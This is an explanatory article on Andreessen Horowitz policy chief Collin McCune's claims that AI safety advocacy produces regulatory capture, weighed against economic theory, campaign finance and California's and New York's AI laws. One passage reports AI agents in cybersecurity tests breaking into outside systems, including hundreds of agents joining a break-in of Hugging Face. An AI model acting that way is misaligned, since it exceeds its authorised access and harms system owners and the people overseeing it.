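# Collin McCune's dispute with AI safety advocates over regulatory capture

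## Who McCune is and what he means by regulatory capture

Collin McCune is head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm known as a16z. He argues that fear of AI catastrophe produces laws that protect the largest technology companies from startups. He puts much of the blame on AI safety advocates, who campaign for rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. He especially blames effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning and includes donors who fund work on AI risk. Safety advocates and the state legislators who sponsor AI bills answer that their bills exempt startups, that most large AI companies resisted them, and that a16z is itself trying to control the rules. Each side accuses the other of something close to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves a private interest instead of the public.

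### From Capitol Hill to a16z

McCune spent more than a decade on the staff of Congress. According to his official a16z biography, *Collin McCune*, he negotiated transport bills for one House committee, oversaw floor procedure as policy director of the Rules Committee, and finished as deputy staff director of the House Financial Services Committee, where he advised the Republican Patrick McHenry and worked on digital asset legislation. He joined a16z's cryptocurrency arm in early November 2022, as the exchange FTX was collapsing. In an interview that December for *Unlike Washington, Andreessen Horowitz has a plan to push forward crypto legislation* (Schwartz, 2022), he described himself as a bridge between the crypto community and Washington. He now oversees political and policy strategy for the whole firm.

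McCune spent years in financial regulation and takes many of his examples from it, such as small banks after the 2008 crisis, securities law, and industry bodies that write their own rules.

A venture capital firm raises money from investors, buys stakes in young companies and profits if those stakes grow in value. a16z therefore has a financial interest in AI law, which its staff do not hide. Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy and McCune's frequent co-author, argued on the podcast *The Little Tech Agenda for AI* (2025) that the firm's funds run for ten years, so scams and dangerous products would hurt its returns. McCune said on the same podcast that he tells lawmakers the firm's interests match the country's, and conceded that this sounds like "pitching my book". The argument is only partly convincing. A ten-year horizon gives an investor reason to worry about products that customers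 will come to hate, but much less reason to worry about harm to people who never bought the product, or about a disaster that will probably not happen before the fund closes.

### Little Tech and "regulate use, not development"

In July 2024, the firm's founders set out their political programme in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). They used "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the incumbents of Big Tech, which are large established firms that gain if new rivals stay out. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to back or oppose politicians on that issue alone, whatever their party.

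McCune summarizes his argument by saying that five people in a garage cannot comply with rules built for a company with a thousand-person compliance team. Perault says that many firms in the portfolio have no general counsel and nobody who follows legislation. In a 2026 podcast, *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, he and McCune discussed a state bill that Perault said would have put one portfolio company out of business, though the company did not know the bill existed. Perault named neither the company nor the bill, so the story cannot be checked.

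This concern underlies the firm's rule that AI law should regulate use, not development. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, used the example of a hammer. The law punishes someone who hurts another person with a hammer, but it has no separate regime for how people make hammers. McCune endorsed the same rule in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, where Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) told the White House that no law dictates how to build a computer. American law does regulate the design of cars, aircraft and medicines before anyone gets hurt, and much of the dispute is over whether AI is more like those products or more like hammers and computers.

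A law against committing fraud with AI would be a rule on use, while a requirement that a new model reach a set score on a government test before its developer may release it would be a rule on development. Perault calls such a requirement a form of licensing because the developer needs official permission.

His favourite real case, Colorado, is less clear-cut. Colorado passed a law requiring companies to decide whether they are putting AI to a "high-risk" use and, if so, to assess its likely effects, including bias. Perault preferred an alternative that simply confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. But the Colorado duties already depend on how a company uses AI, and a16z dislikes them because they apply before any harm has occurred. The slogan thus covers two separate preferences, one for regulating users over makers and one for punishing harm over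 requiring precautions.

Perault more or less accepts the second preference. When asked whether the firm wants to deal with harms only after they happen, he said the legal system generally works this way, and compared advance checks on AI to punishing people for crimes they seem likely to commit. He also acknowledged that existing law is "a good place to start" and probably not the end. Safety advocates object mainly to waiting until harm occurs, because a penalty is poor protection against a harm too large for anyone to repair or pay for.

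The firm also applies its rule less strictly than it sounds. McCune says he cannot think of a case in which a16z argued for no regulation at all, and *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, published by a16z, includes protection against catastrophic cyber risks and a national standard for AI model transparency among its nine pillars. A transparency standard applies to a model and its developer regardless of how the model is later used. McCune has nonetheless criticised disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 as barriers that companies with the most lawyers can clear. The disagreement over disclosure may be more about what must be disclosed and which government requires it than about whether the law should apply to developers.

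### What economists mean by capture

The modern idea of capture comes largely from the Chicago economist George Stigler. In 1971 Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit. (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

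Stigler argued that a powerful industry would prefer rules to cash because cash would attract newcomers who would take a share of it. American oil refiners, for example, benefited from import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. If the government had paid them directly instead, new refiners would have entered the industry and reduced each firm's share. Controlling entry prevents this, so Stigler predicted that every industry with enough political power would try to keep new rivals out or slow their growth. McCune's worry about startups comes directly from that prediction.

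The trucking industry gave Stigler a test. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks, and railroads, which were losing short-distance freight to trucks, had an interest in low limits. Stigler fitted an equation across 48 states:

weight limit = a + b × (trucks per 1,000 farm workers) + c × (average length of rail haul) + d × (share of roads with a good surface)

As he expected, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where rail journeys were long enough that trucks posed little threat, and where the roads could take the weight. The equation accounted for about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The rules matched the interests, but that alone doesn't show who lobbied for what. Texas and Louisiana provide better evidence, because their payload limits are hard to explain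 by road safety. Both states capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, which did not compete with the railroad.

Stigler found that regulation does not always favour large firms. Politicians listen to small firms too, and he thought that small firms often get more from a regulated market than from an open one. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. Exemptions for small developers in AI laws would probably not have surprised him.

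Later scholars found Stigler's "as a rule" much too strong; a commentary in ProMarket lists it first among the article's weaknesses. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, set a more demanding standard in their 2014 book *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. By their definition, capture happens when an industry repeatedly and deliberately turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it must say what the public interest would have required, show that policy moved away from this and towards the industry, and show that the industry intended and worked for this change. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule, from weak capture, where the rule still does more good than harm.

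### Influence, burden and capture

By this standard, McCune's case contains three different complaints, and he moves between them quickly. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) wrote that advocacy groups use doomsday scenarios to shape legislation, that compliance costs drive small companies out of business, and that regulation becomes a moat around incumbents. All three could be true, but they need different evidence.

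McCune's complaint about doomsday scenarios concerns influence. A movement that persuades lawmakers to fear the wrong thing may cause bad laws, and its funding is a fair subject for scrutiny, as McCune insists in his account of effective altruist money. But a donor who wants to prevent a catastrophe does not gain a market by succeeding. To show regulatory capture, McCune has to connect the campaigners to someone who profits. He asserts this connection in his essay, saying that the groups' backers "often have a vested interest" in slowing down competitors, but he does not name a group or a backer.

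McCune also warns that regulation can cost small firms relatively more than large ones. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. He writes that more than a thousand community banks have closed since, while the largest banks grew. The number of small American banks had been falling for decades before 2010, so the law can't explain the whole decline, though it may well have sped it up. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates the economist Sam Peltzman's view that the costs of Dodd-Frank pushed out many smaller banks, and that proving a new drug safe likewise costs a small company relatively more than a large one. But his point is that rules with real benefits for health or safety can have this side effect. It can occur even if nobody has captured the drug regulator. A burden on small firms is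 a good reason to change a rule or exempt them from it, but it is weak evidence of who wrote the rule.

Regulatory capture, in the strict sense, occurs only when incumbents shape the rules for their own benefit. a16z uses this definition when it defines the term at all. Andreessen and Horowitz describe established companies entering politics to build a wall of regulation that startups cannot climb. McCune has the same thing in mind when he explains "how the regulatory capture game works" by imagining that the ten biggest AI laboratories write tests for the whole industry and a regulator approves them. His explicit definition is sound, but he tends to extend the word to laws that are merely expensive or that people he distrusts support.

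### Bootleggers and Baptists

McCune connects the three complaints with a model from the economist Bruce Yandle. In the late 1970s, Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected industry to favor cheaper rules, but some industry representatives did not oppose the costly ones, and a few feared that he might get rid of them. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support such laws on moral grounds, which gives politicians a reason they can state in public. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support the laws because they gain customers when their legal competitors are closed.

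McCune credits Marc Andreessen with applying the idea of regulatory capture to AI. He describes safety campaigners as "idealists" who believe they are protecting the public, and the companies behind them as "opportunists" who are knowingly protecting their market share.

Pointing out that the campaigners are sincere, a common reply to a charge like this, does not rebut it. In the model, the Baptists mean every word, and they would be less useful to the bootlegger if they didn't. A safety advocate could give away a fortune out of honest fear and still help to pass a law that an incumbent had quietly shaped.

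Under the bootleggers-and-Baptists model, McCune would still need evidence that AI companies helped bring about a safety law, because the bootleggers would have made the same money on Sundays if the Baptists had won without their help. The fact that a large AI company would gain from a safety law is therefore only weak evidence that it brought the law about. It is a reason to look for lobbying records, drafts containing the company's wording, or payments to the campaigners. Evidence that the company fought the law would count against its having done so, at least for that company and that version of the bill. Even if an alliance were proven, the law could still be a good one, since the campaigners may be right about the harm, as Baptists may be about drink.

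The same reasoning applies to people who want fewer rules. The working paper *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) extends Yandle's theory to deregulation and concludes that the pattern is universal. a16z makes a public-spirited argument about jobs, startups and competition with China, and it also has a financial interest in the companies it invests in. Its critics cannot refute the argument by pointing to that interest, just as McCune cannot refute a safety argument by pointing to a company that might profit from it.

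### The people on the other side

McCune's opponents are a loose group. In California, where outside organisations can formally sponsor a bill, the sponsors of SB 53 included Encode, an advocacy group that grew out of youth activism, and the Secure AI Project, a policy nonprofit. State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 and the broader SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. State senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored New York's counterpart, the RAISE Act. These legislators and groups defend specific legislation, and they do not all share the beliefs about AI that McCune attributes to effective altruists.

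Few of the replies on record name McCune. Most address a16z, its founders or the AI industry as a whole, so they should not be read as a personal exchange. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, written for The Midas Project, Johnston (2026) surveys 18 of the firm's investments and objects that its partners want to write the rules while funding companies that, in his account, exploit gaps in consumer protection or break the law. On Techdirt's *a16z* page, a collection of posts about the firm, Mike Masnick finds Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's talk of Little Tech hollow because Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, one of the largest technology companies. This criticism concerns the founders' credibility and does not address McCune's argument about compliance costs.

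Asad Ramzanali shares the concern for startups but offers a more substantive challenge. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Outlines Bipartisan Policy Agenda to Empower “Little Tech”* presents his rival programme, which treats the belief that startups do best when government stays out as an assumption and proposes federal and state action to reduce the dominance of the largest companies. On that view, protecting small firms may take more regulation of incumbents.

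## The claim that fear and effective altruist money set the agenda

McCune gave his fullest history of AI policy in the podcast he and Perault released in September 2025. He began in 2023, when the heads of AI companies went to the Senate, asked for regulation and, by his account, warned that everyone would soon be dead. Congress, he said, "absolutely freaked out". He said President Biden's executive order on AI followed and encouraged state bills that a16z opposes and several federal proposals that he considers badly thought through.

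McCune believes that money, as well as testimony, contributed to this. He says effective altruists had spent large sums over ten years to influence think tanks and nonprofits in Washington and the state capitals, until policymakers were ready to fear the technology. He traces the EU AI Act, the European Union's broad AI law, to the same campaign, and says it also helped defeat a proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. He says the other side's spending has "dwarfed" the industry's political money, and that a16z is only catching up.

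### What the Senate heard in 2023

McCune places the decisive hearings in the autumn of 2023, but the most alarming testimony came earlier, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he gives his worst fear as "significant harm to the world" and adds that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, had read out an older line of Altman's that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and had then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman talked about jobs in reply, and named his worst fears only after another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, remarked that he had never done so.

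The July hearing was more pessimistic. Its transcript, which has the same main title, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), contains the two forecasts closest to McCune's "five years", though neither predicted that everyone would be dead by then. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI tools could already supply some of the missing steps in making a biological weapon, though unreliably. Extrapolating two to three years ahead, he saw a substantial risk that they would supply all of them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, said that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away, and that the shorter timeline, "say, 5 years", was really worrisome.

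Bengio also told the senators that Altman had said AI could go "terribly wrong", though Altman's word, ten weeks earlier, was "quite". McCune's version of the warning is much stronger than Bengio's, with the executives all but telling senators to go home and hug their families.

His date does fit two meetings in September. On the 12th, according to Miller's *Transcript* (2023), Microsoft's president Brad Smith asked the subcommittee to require licences for advanced models, while Nvidia's chief scientist William Dally told it that uncontrollable general AI was "science fiction, not reality". Axios' *CEOs tell senators* (2023) reported that more than 60 senators met Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other leaders behind closed doors the next day. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer said he asked the guests whether government should regulate AI and every one of them raised a hand, according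 to Jalonick and O'Brien's *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023). Musk told reporters afterwards that there was an "above zero" chance of AI killing everyone, but that he thought the chance was low, according to SiliconANGLE's *Musk says AI could ‘kill us all’* (2023). McCune may be remembering that remark.

McCune is right about the mood in the Senate, though. Senator Richard Durbin said in May that he could not recall large companies coming to the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them". Blumenthal opened the July hearing by talking about human extinction, and later told the witnesses that they all seemed to agree superhuman AI was perhaps a couple of years away. Bengio reminded him that it might take a couple of decades.

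Extinction was one fear among several. In May, Blumenthal said his nightmare was mass unemployment. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said in July that the "true nightmare" was AI in the hands of one, two or three corporations, which is close to what McCune says he fears. Both senators often brought up social media, which they thought Congress had failed to regulate in time. Perault gives the same explanation on the podcast, saying that politicians who regretted missing their chance with social media saw AI as a "do-over". McCune adds another explanation that, like Perault's, doesn't depend on effective altruist money: Biden had appointed officials with a background in consumer protection who saw it as their job to go after private companies.

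### From alarm to legislation

The dates are consistent with McCune's sequence but do little to prove it. Biden signed his executive order on 30 October 2023, after all of these meetings. But the White House had already obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies in July, so the September meetings were not the "starting gun". In Europe, DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* noted that two parliamentary committees had backed draft AI rules a week before Altman testified. The American hearings therefore cannot have started that law. McCune attributes it to the ten-year campaign instead, which the dates don't rule out.

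McCune has some support from inside the movement. Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of work on AI risk, gets its money mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. One of its grantmakers has written that most concrete progress against the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes, and gave the draft code of practice under the EU AI Act and American controls on chip exports as arguable examples. People who fund a cause have reason to think their money worked, but the grantmaker's account is much the same as McCune's, even though the grantmaker approves of the influence it describes.

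The claim accounts for only part of what McCune wants to explain. The Colorado law that a16z often criticises is about bias in automated decisions, which is not what these donors mainly worry about. Alarm in Congress also faded, so if effective altruists did set the agenda in Washington in 2023, they lost control of it fairly quickly. By 2024 IBM and Meta were leading a loose lobbying effort, which included Nvidia and a16z, that promoted AI as a business opportunity and argued that strict safety rules would help China. Representative Ted Lieu of California, who had been openly frightened by advanced AI in 2023, now wanted to know what the specific threat was before he would legislate.

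McCune's account of the 2025 moratorium is more careful than his general theory. The House had put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into President Trump's tax and spending bill. According to *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), both a16z and OpenAI supported the idea, which died in the Senate after opposition from both parties. McCune says that safety campaigners used "all of their tentacles" against it and brought in other industries to help. He also says that many people misread the proposal as a ban on every state law. Because the bill moved through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the majority party pass a bill without the other party's votes, he thinks one or two Republican senators were enough to sink the provision. He says the main cause was that its supporters "were just not organized".

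The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That count probably exaggerates the hostility, since few senators will defend a provision that is already lost. A more informative fact is that Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wrote the amendment. At the 2023 hearings, she had questioned witnesses about Nashville songwriters whose work AI could imitate and about children harmed by social media. Safety groups may well have worked with the music industry in 2025, but Blackburn already cared about the industry.

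### Whether industry money is "dwarfed"

McCune gave no figure for the other side's spending. The best-known figure comes from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency. In November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the number to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps the organisations concerned with AI catastrophe. She counts hundreds of them and finds that much of their money comes from a few donors: Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn of Skype, Vitalik Buterin of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of FTX. She estimates that these donors have put more than $1 billion into efforts to study or reduce existential risk from AI, with Open Philanthropy giving by far the most.

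Sacks calls this "propaganda money", but Weiss-Blatt's total also includes technical research on how to make AI systems behave as intended. Neither Sacks nor McCune separates grants for such research, such as those to university laboratories, from grants to lobby Congress. McCune's argument about think tanks and state capitals depends only on the share spent on policy.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks of AI and realise its benefits, and that much of its giving goes to scientific and technological progress. Roytburg describes Open Philanthropy's approach to AI as more technical than that of the groups demanding a pause in development. But the funder's description of its work is vague enough to cover a lot of politics. Moskovitz's foundation also supports the Horizon fellowship, which places technology specialists in government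 offices and think tanks in Washington. McCune has this sort of influence in mind, and funding it may change more laws than funding laboratory research.

If the whole billion dollars counts, research included, the philanthropic total averages about $100 million a year over McCune's ten years. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that a16z helped launch in August 2025, had raised more than $140 million by October 2026. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's fundraising works out to roughly $120 million a year for one industry election fund, more than the average for the entire philanthropic effort.

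McCune has a better case on federal lobbying, at least against the specialist AI companies. OpenAI reported spending only $1.76 million on it in 2024, and policy grants from the safety side could easily exceed that. Meta reported about $24.4 million for the same year, but its lobbyists also work on privacy, tax and much else, so the filings don't show how much it spent lobbying on AI. Lobbying reports also leave out some spending on policy research and public relations.

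"Dwarfed" is therefore true if one compares a decade of giving for every purpose with the industry's new election fund. McCune has not shown that it is true for policy money alone, or year by year. Some people on the other side did not see themselves as well funded. On the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to effective altruism, complained after Leading the Future's launch that the safety movement had "underperformed politically". People connected with FTX had led the movement's early political work, and the exchange's collapse ruined that work and discredited later attempts. Alexander was asking his readers for donations, so he had a reason to make his side look weak.

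### The election money of 2025 and 2026

Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics* reports that it was modeled on Fairshake, a pro-cryptocurrency political network that spent about $135 million on the 2024 elections, often on attack advertisements that never mentioned cryptocurrency. In a post on X, McCune said that a16z wanted to support politicians who understood the promise of AI, and warned that the wrong policies would risk "ceding the future of AI" and with it American economic strength and national security. He said on the podcast that a16z donated partly because of what it had learned from the moratorium's defeat.

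Leading the Future's most prominent target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of the most advanced models, and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network spent $8.2 million against him, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, though it is hard to say whether the advertisements decided the race. But Lasher has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

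On the other side, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose affiliated super PACs support candidates of both parties who favour AI safety rules. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), citing a tracker of federal filings, reports that as of 6 November, super PACs on the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on the midterm elections and those opposing them had spent $44.4 million.

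The larger figure includes two populist groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, so not all of it is effective altruist money. Their backers include tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors, and the groups object more to the people who control the technology than to the technology itself. Money from Anthropic, a leading AI company, also counts toward the safety side. The industry's figure is far below the $140 million that Leading the Future had raised. One reason may be that the network includes nonprofits, while the tracker counts only election spending reported to the Federal Election Commission. The network also finished with more than $20 million unspent, even though Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected.

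Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. The populist groups opposed ten candidates in the general election, and all ten lost. But most of those candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from the Democratic wave.

These totals can't settle McCune's September 2025 claim that grants over the previous decade had shaped what think tanks wrote and officials believed. The money of 2026 paid mostly for campaign advertising. Much of it came from people who had no part in the events he described, and some of them gave in response to Leading the Future. A safety-side lead in 2026 doesn't show who influenced Biden's order in 2023, and an industry lead would not have refuted McCune.

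### Whether the warnings had evidence behind them

Knowing who paid for the warnings would not settle whether they were true. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that when some wealthy people agree a risk is serious, this "isn't an argument against it". He also pointed out that most people who fear AI are worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than the dangers the donors talk about. This is a problem for Sacks's view that the donors manufactured the public's distrust.

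There was some evidence in 2023, but it was thin. Amodei's warning rested on a six-month study that Anthropic had carried out with biosecurity experts, and he told senators that current systems filled the gaps "incompletely and unreliably". McCune calls such testimony speculation, and he has a point about the frightening part, which was extrapolation. But Amodei was forecasting what AI systems would be able to do, so testing later models is the way to check his forecast, and a lack of attacks would not prove it wrong.

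Stuart Russell's warning from that July has held up better. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked Congress to require a kill switch for AI systems that "break into other computers". In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 700 of them had joined the attack. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) described four cases in which its own models entered real outside systems during tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet.

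a16z has a test for such cases. As Perault summarises it on the podcast, crediting his colleague Martin Casado, policy should respond when AI brings additional risk beyond what was there before. The firm could reply that hacking is old and already illegal. But hundreds of agents joining a break-in that their developer had not asked for is hard to describe as an old risk. These break-ins also happened while companies were testing their own models, with no customer misusing anything, and a rule that regulates only use would not obviously reach them. By the firm's own test there is now a case for some law on how developers contain the agents they are testing. The incidents are much weaker evidence that everyone will be dead in five years, but that was McCune's paraphrase.

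## The claim that safety laws burden startups and protect large firms

McCune's argument that compliance costs burden startups does not depend on who funded the warnings about AI, so it could be correct even if he is wrong about effective altruist funding.

### Compliance as a fixed cost

Much of the cost of obeying a law is fixed, meaning that it does not grow with the company. A firm has to find out whether the law applies to it, hire a lawyer, write policies and file reports, and this work is much the same whether the firm has ten customers or ten million. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* applies this idea to state AI bills, arguing that their costs will fall hardest on startups because larger firms can absorb them more easily.

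If a hypothetical AI law cost every company $500,000 a year, a startup with $5 million in revenue would spend 10 percent of its revenue on compliance, while a company with $50 billion would spend 0.001 percent. If the startup gave up, the large company would have one fewer competitor at little cost to itself.

Suppose the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million. The startup pays nothing, and the large company still pays 0.001 percent of its revenue. The burden is heaviest for a company just above the threshold, which pays $500,000 out of $500 million, or 0.1 percent. Even if compliance cost ten times as much, that company would pay only 1 percent. This exemption removes most of the fixed-cost argument. The rest depends on whether the threshold stays at $500 million and whether compliance costs reach exempt companies in some other way.

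### What California's SB 53 requires

SB 53 has two such thresholds, one for computing power and one for revenue. In its analysis of the near-final bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explains that a "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps). A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties.

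| Subject | Every frontier developer | Additional duties above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Publish basic facts, such as its languages, intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Safety plan | None | Write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and review it every year |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None |
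| Models in internal use | None | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
| Whistleblowers | Do not punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Run an anonymous reporting channel |

Under the bill, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. The committee describes fines only for large frontier developers, of up to $1 million per violation.

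SB 53 requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety plan, but it does not set a safety standard that a model must meet. It is therefore not a licensing regime, even though it regulates development in the sense that a16z dislikes.

Most startups that use AI build on someone else's model. *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, points out that California counts the computing power used for later modifications as well as for the original training. However, the committee's definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used", and a startup making modest changes to a very large model would not come near 10^26 operations of its own. Three business associations still wanted the bill to be clearer about who is responsible for a model that another company has modified.

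SB 53 became easier on smaller companies as it moved through the legislature. Late amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed a requirement for independent audits and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The committee says the changes responded to opponents' concerns. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

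### New York's RAISE Act before and after signing

The New York legislature passed a tougher bill in June 2025. It used the same compute benchmark as California, but its second threshold was $100 million spent on computing power rather than a level of revenue. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* points out that this test would have covered a company with no revenue, possibly including Safe Superintelligence, the startup run by OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever.

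So these bills did affect some startups. But a company that can spend $100 million on computing is very different from McCune's five people in a garage. In the invented example above, its $500,000 in compliance costs would equal half a percent of its spending on computing. The bill also covered some smaller models that developers had "distilled" from larger ones, meaning trained on the larger models' output, but the $100 million threshold kept most small companies out of that provision too.

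The June version gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It barred them from releasing a model if their own tests found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. The changes reduced the fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and moved the start date to 1 January 2027, so in early December 2026 New York developers do not yet have to comply. Not every change helped the industry. The earlier text covered a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's conduct and that conduct was a "substantial factor" in it. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the final law dropped both conditions.

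### The exchange of September 2025

When Newsom signed SB 53, McCune gave it some credit for provisions suited to startups. But he warned that it "risks squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players" (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). He said it set a dangerous precedent for state-by-state regulation that could end in "a patchwork of 50 compliance regimes".

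Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, called the concerns about startups "overblown". He told Nolan that the law applies only to companies whose training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and that most of its duties don't apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue. Sunny Gandhi, Encode's vice president of political affairs, said the law spared startups "disproportionate burdens" while placing the most powerful models under oversight.

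Woodside may have overstated the cost of reaching the threshold. The *SB 53 FAQs*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier draft, estimates that a training run of that size would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. That is still too expensive for an early-stage startup, so the lower figure doesn't support McCune's complaint with respect to direct costs. Neither McCune nor Woodside estimated the cost of compliance.

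McCune had a stronger point when he called SB 53 a precedent, and Woodside's reply did not address it. A startup exempt from SB 53 can still reasonably worry about the next law. But that concern rests on a prediction about other legislation, and McCune's warning about "squeezing out startups" sounded like a claim about SB 53, which Newsom had just signed.

Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, has always presented them as aimed at the largest companies. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. His July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, described SB 53 as a transparency requirement for "the largest AI companies". He told the Assembly committee that the bill would show "safety does not stifle success", but the thresholds are a better defense of the bill than this slogan.

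The sponsors of New York's RAISE Act, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, were angrier. In July 2025, while Hochul was deciding what to do with the bill, they issued a joint statement accusing "Big Tech and venture capitalists" of "spending big money on a disinformation campaign". The statement, Gounardes's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025), did not identify a particular falsehood.

The advertising gives some support to the charge of disinformation. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group that a16z backs, had spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other New York bills. Some of its Facebook ads presented the act as bad for startups, and others on X warned that "overregulation could wipe out thousands of New York Tech jobs". A law for companies that spend $100 million on computing seems unlikely to do that. But the warning was a wild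 prediction about overregulation in general, not a false statement about what a bill says, and "disinformation" implies that the group knew its claims were false. In a more specific complaint, Bores said he had sent drafts to the leading AI companies before introducing the bill, and that some Californian venture capital groups declined to suggest changes and later paid to kill it.

### Whether the exemption will hold

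In California, the legislature decides how long the exemption for startups will last. An early draft of SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer, though according to the *SB 53 FAQs* it forbade extending the definition to less well-resourced companies. The final version requires the Department of Technology to recommend new definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, cautions in *California's AI law works by staying narrow* that the department may not persuade legislators to act.

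There is a serious argument for regulating smaller developers too. The committee notes that as training becomes more efficient, a company may need less computing power to build a model capable of causing a catastrophe. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he similarly warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous as larger ones. The expert group he then appointed cautioned against thresholds based on developer size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model.

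The pressure comes from industry as well as safety advocates. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the committee that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They may have wanted to make the bill less attractive, but if the legislature took their advice, small companies would lose their protection. McCune is right that an exemption is a political decision that later politicians can reverse, but so far California has raised its revenue threshold.

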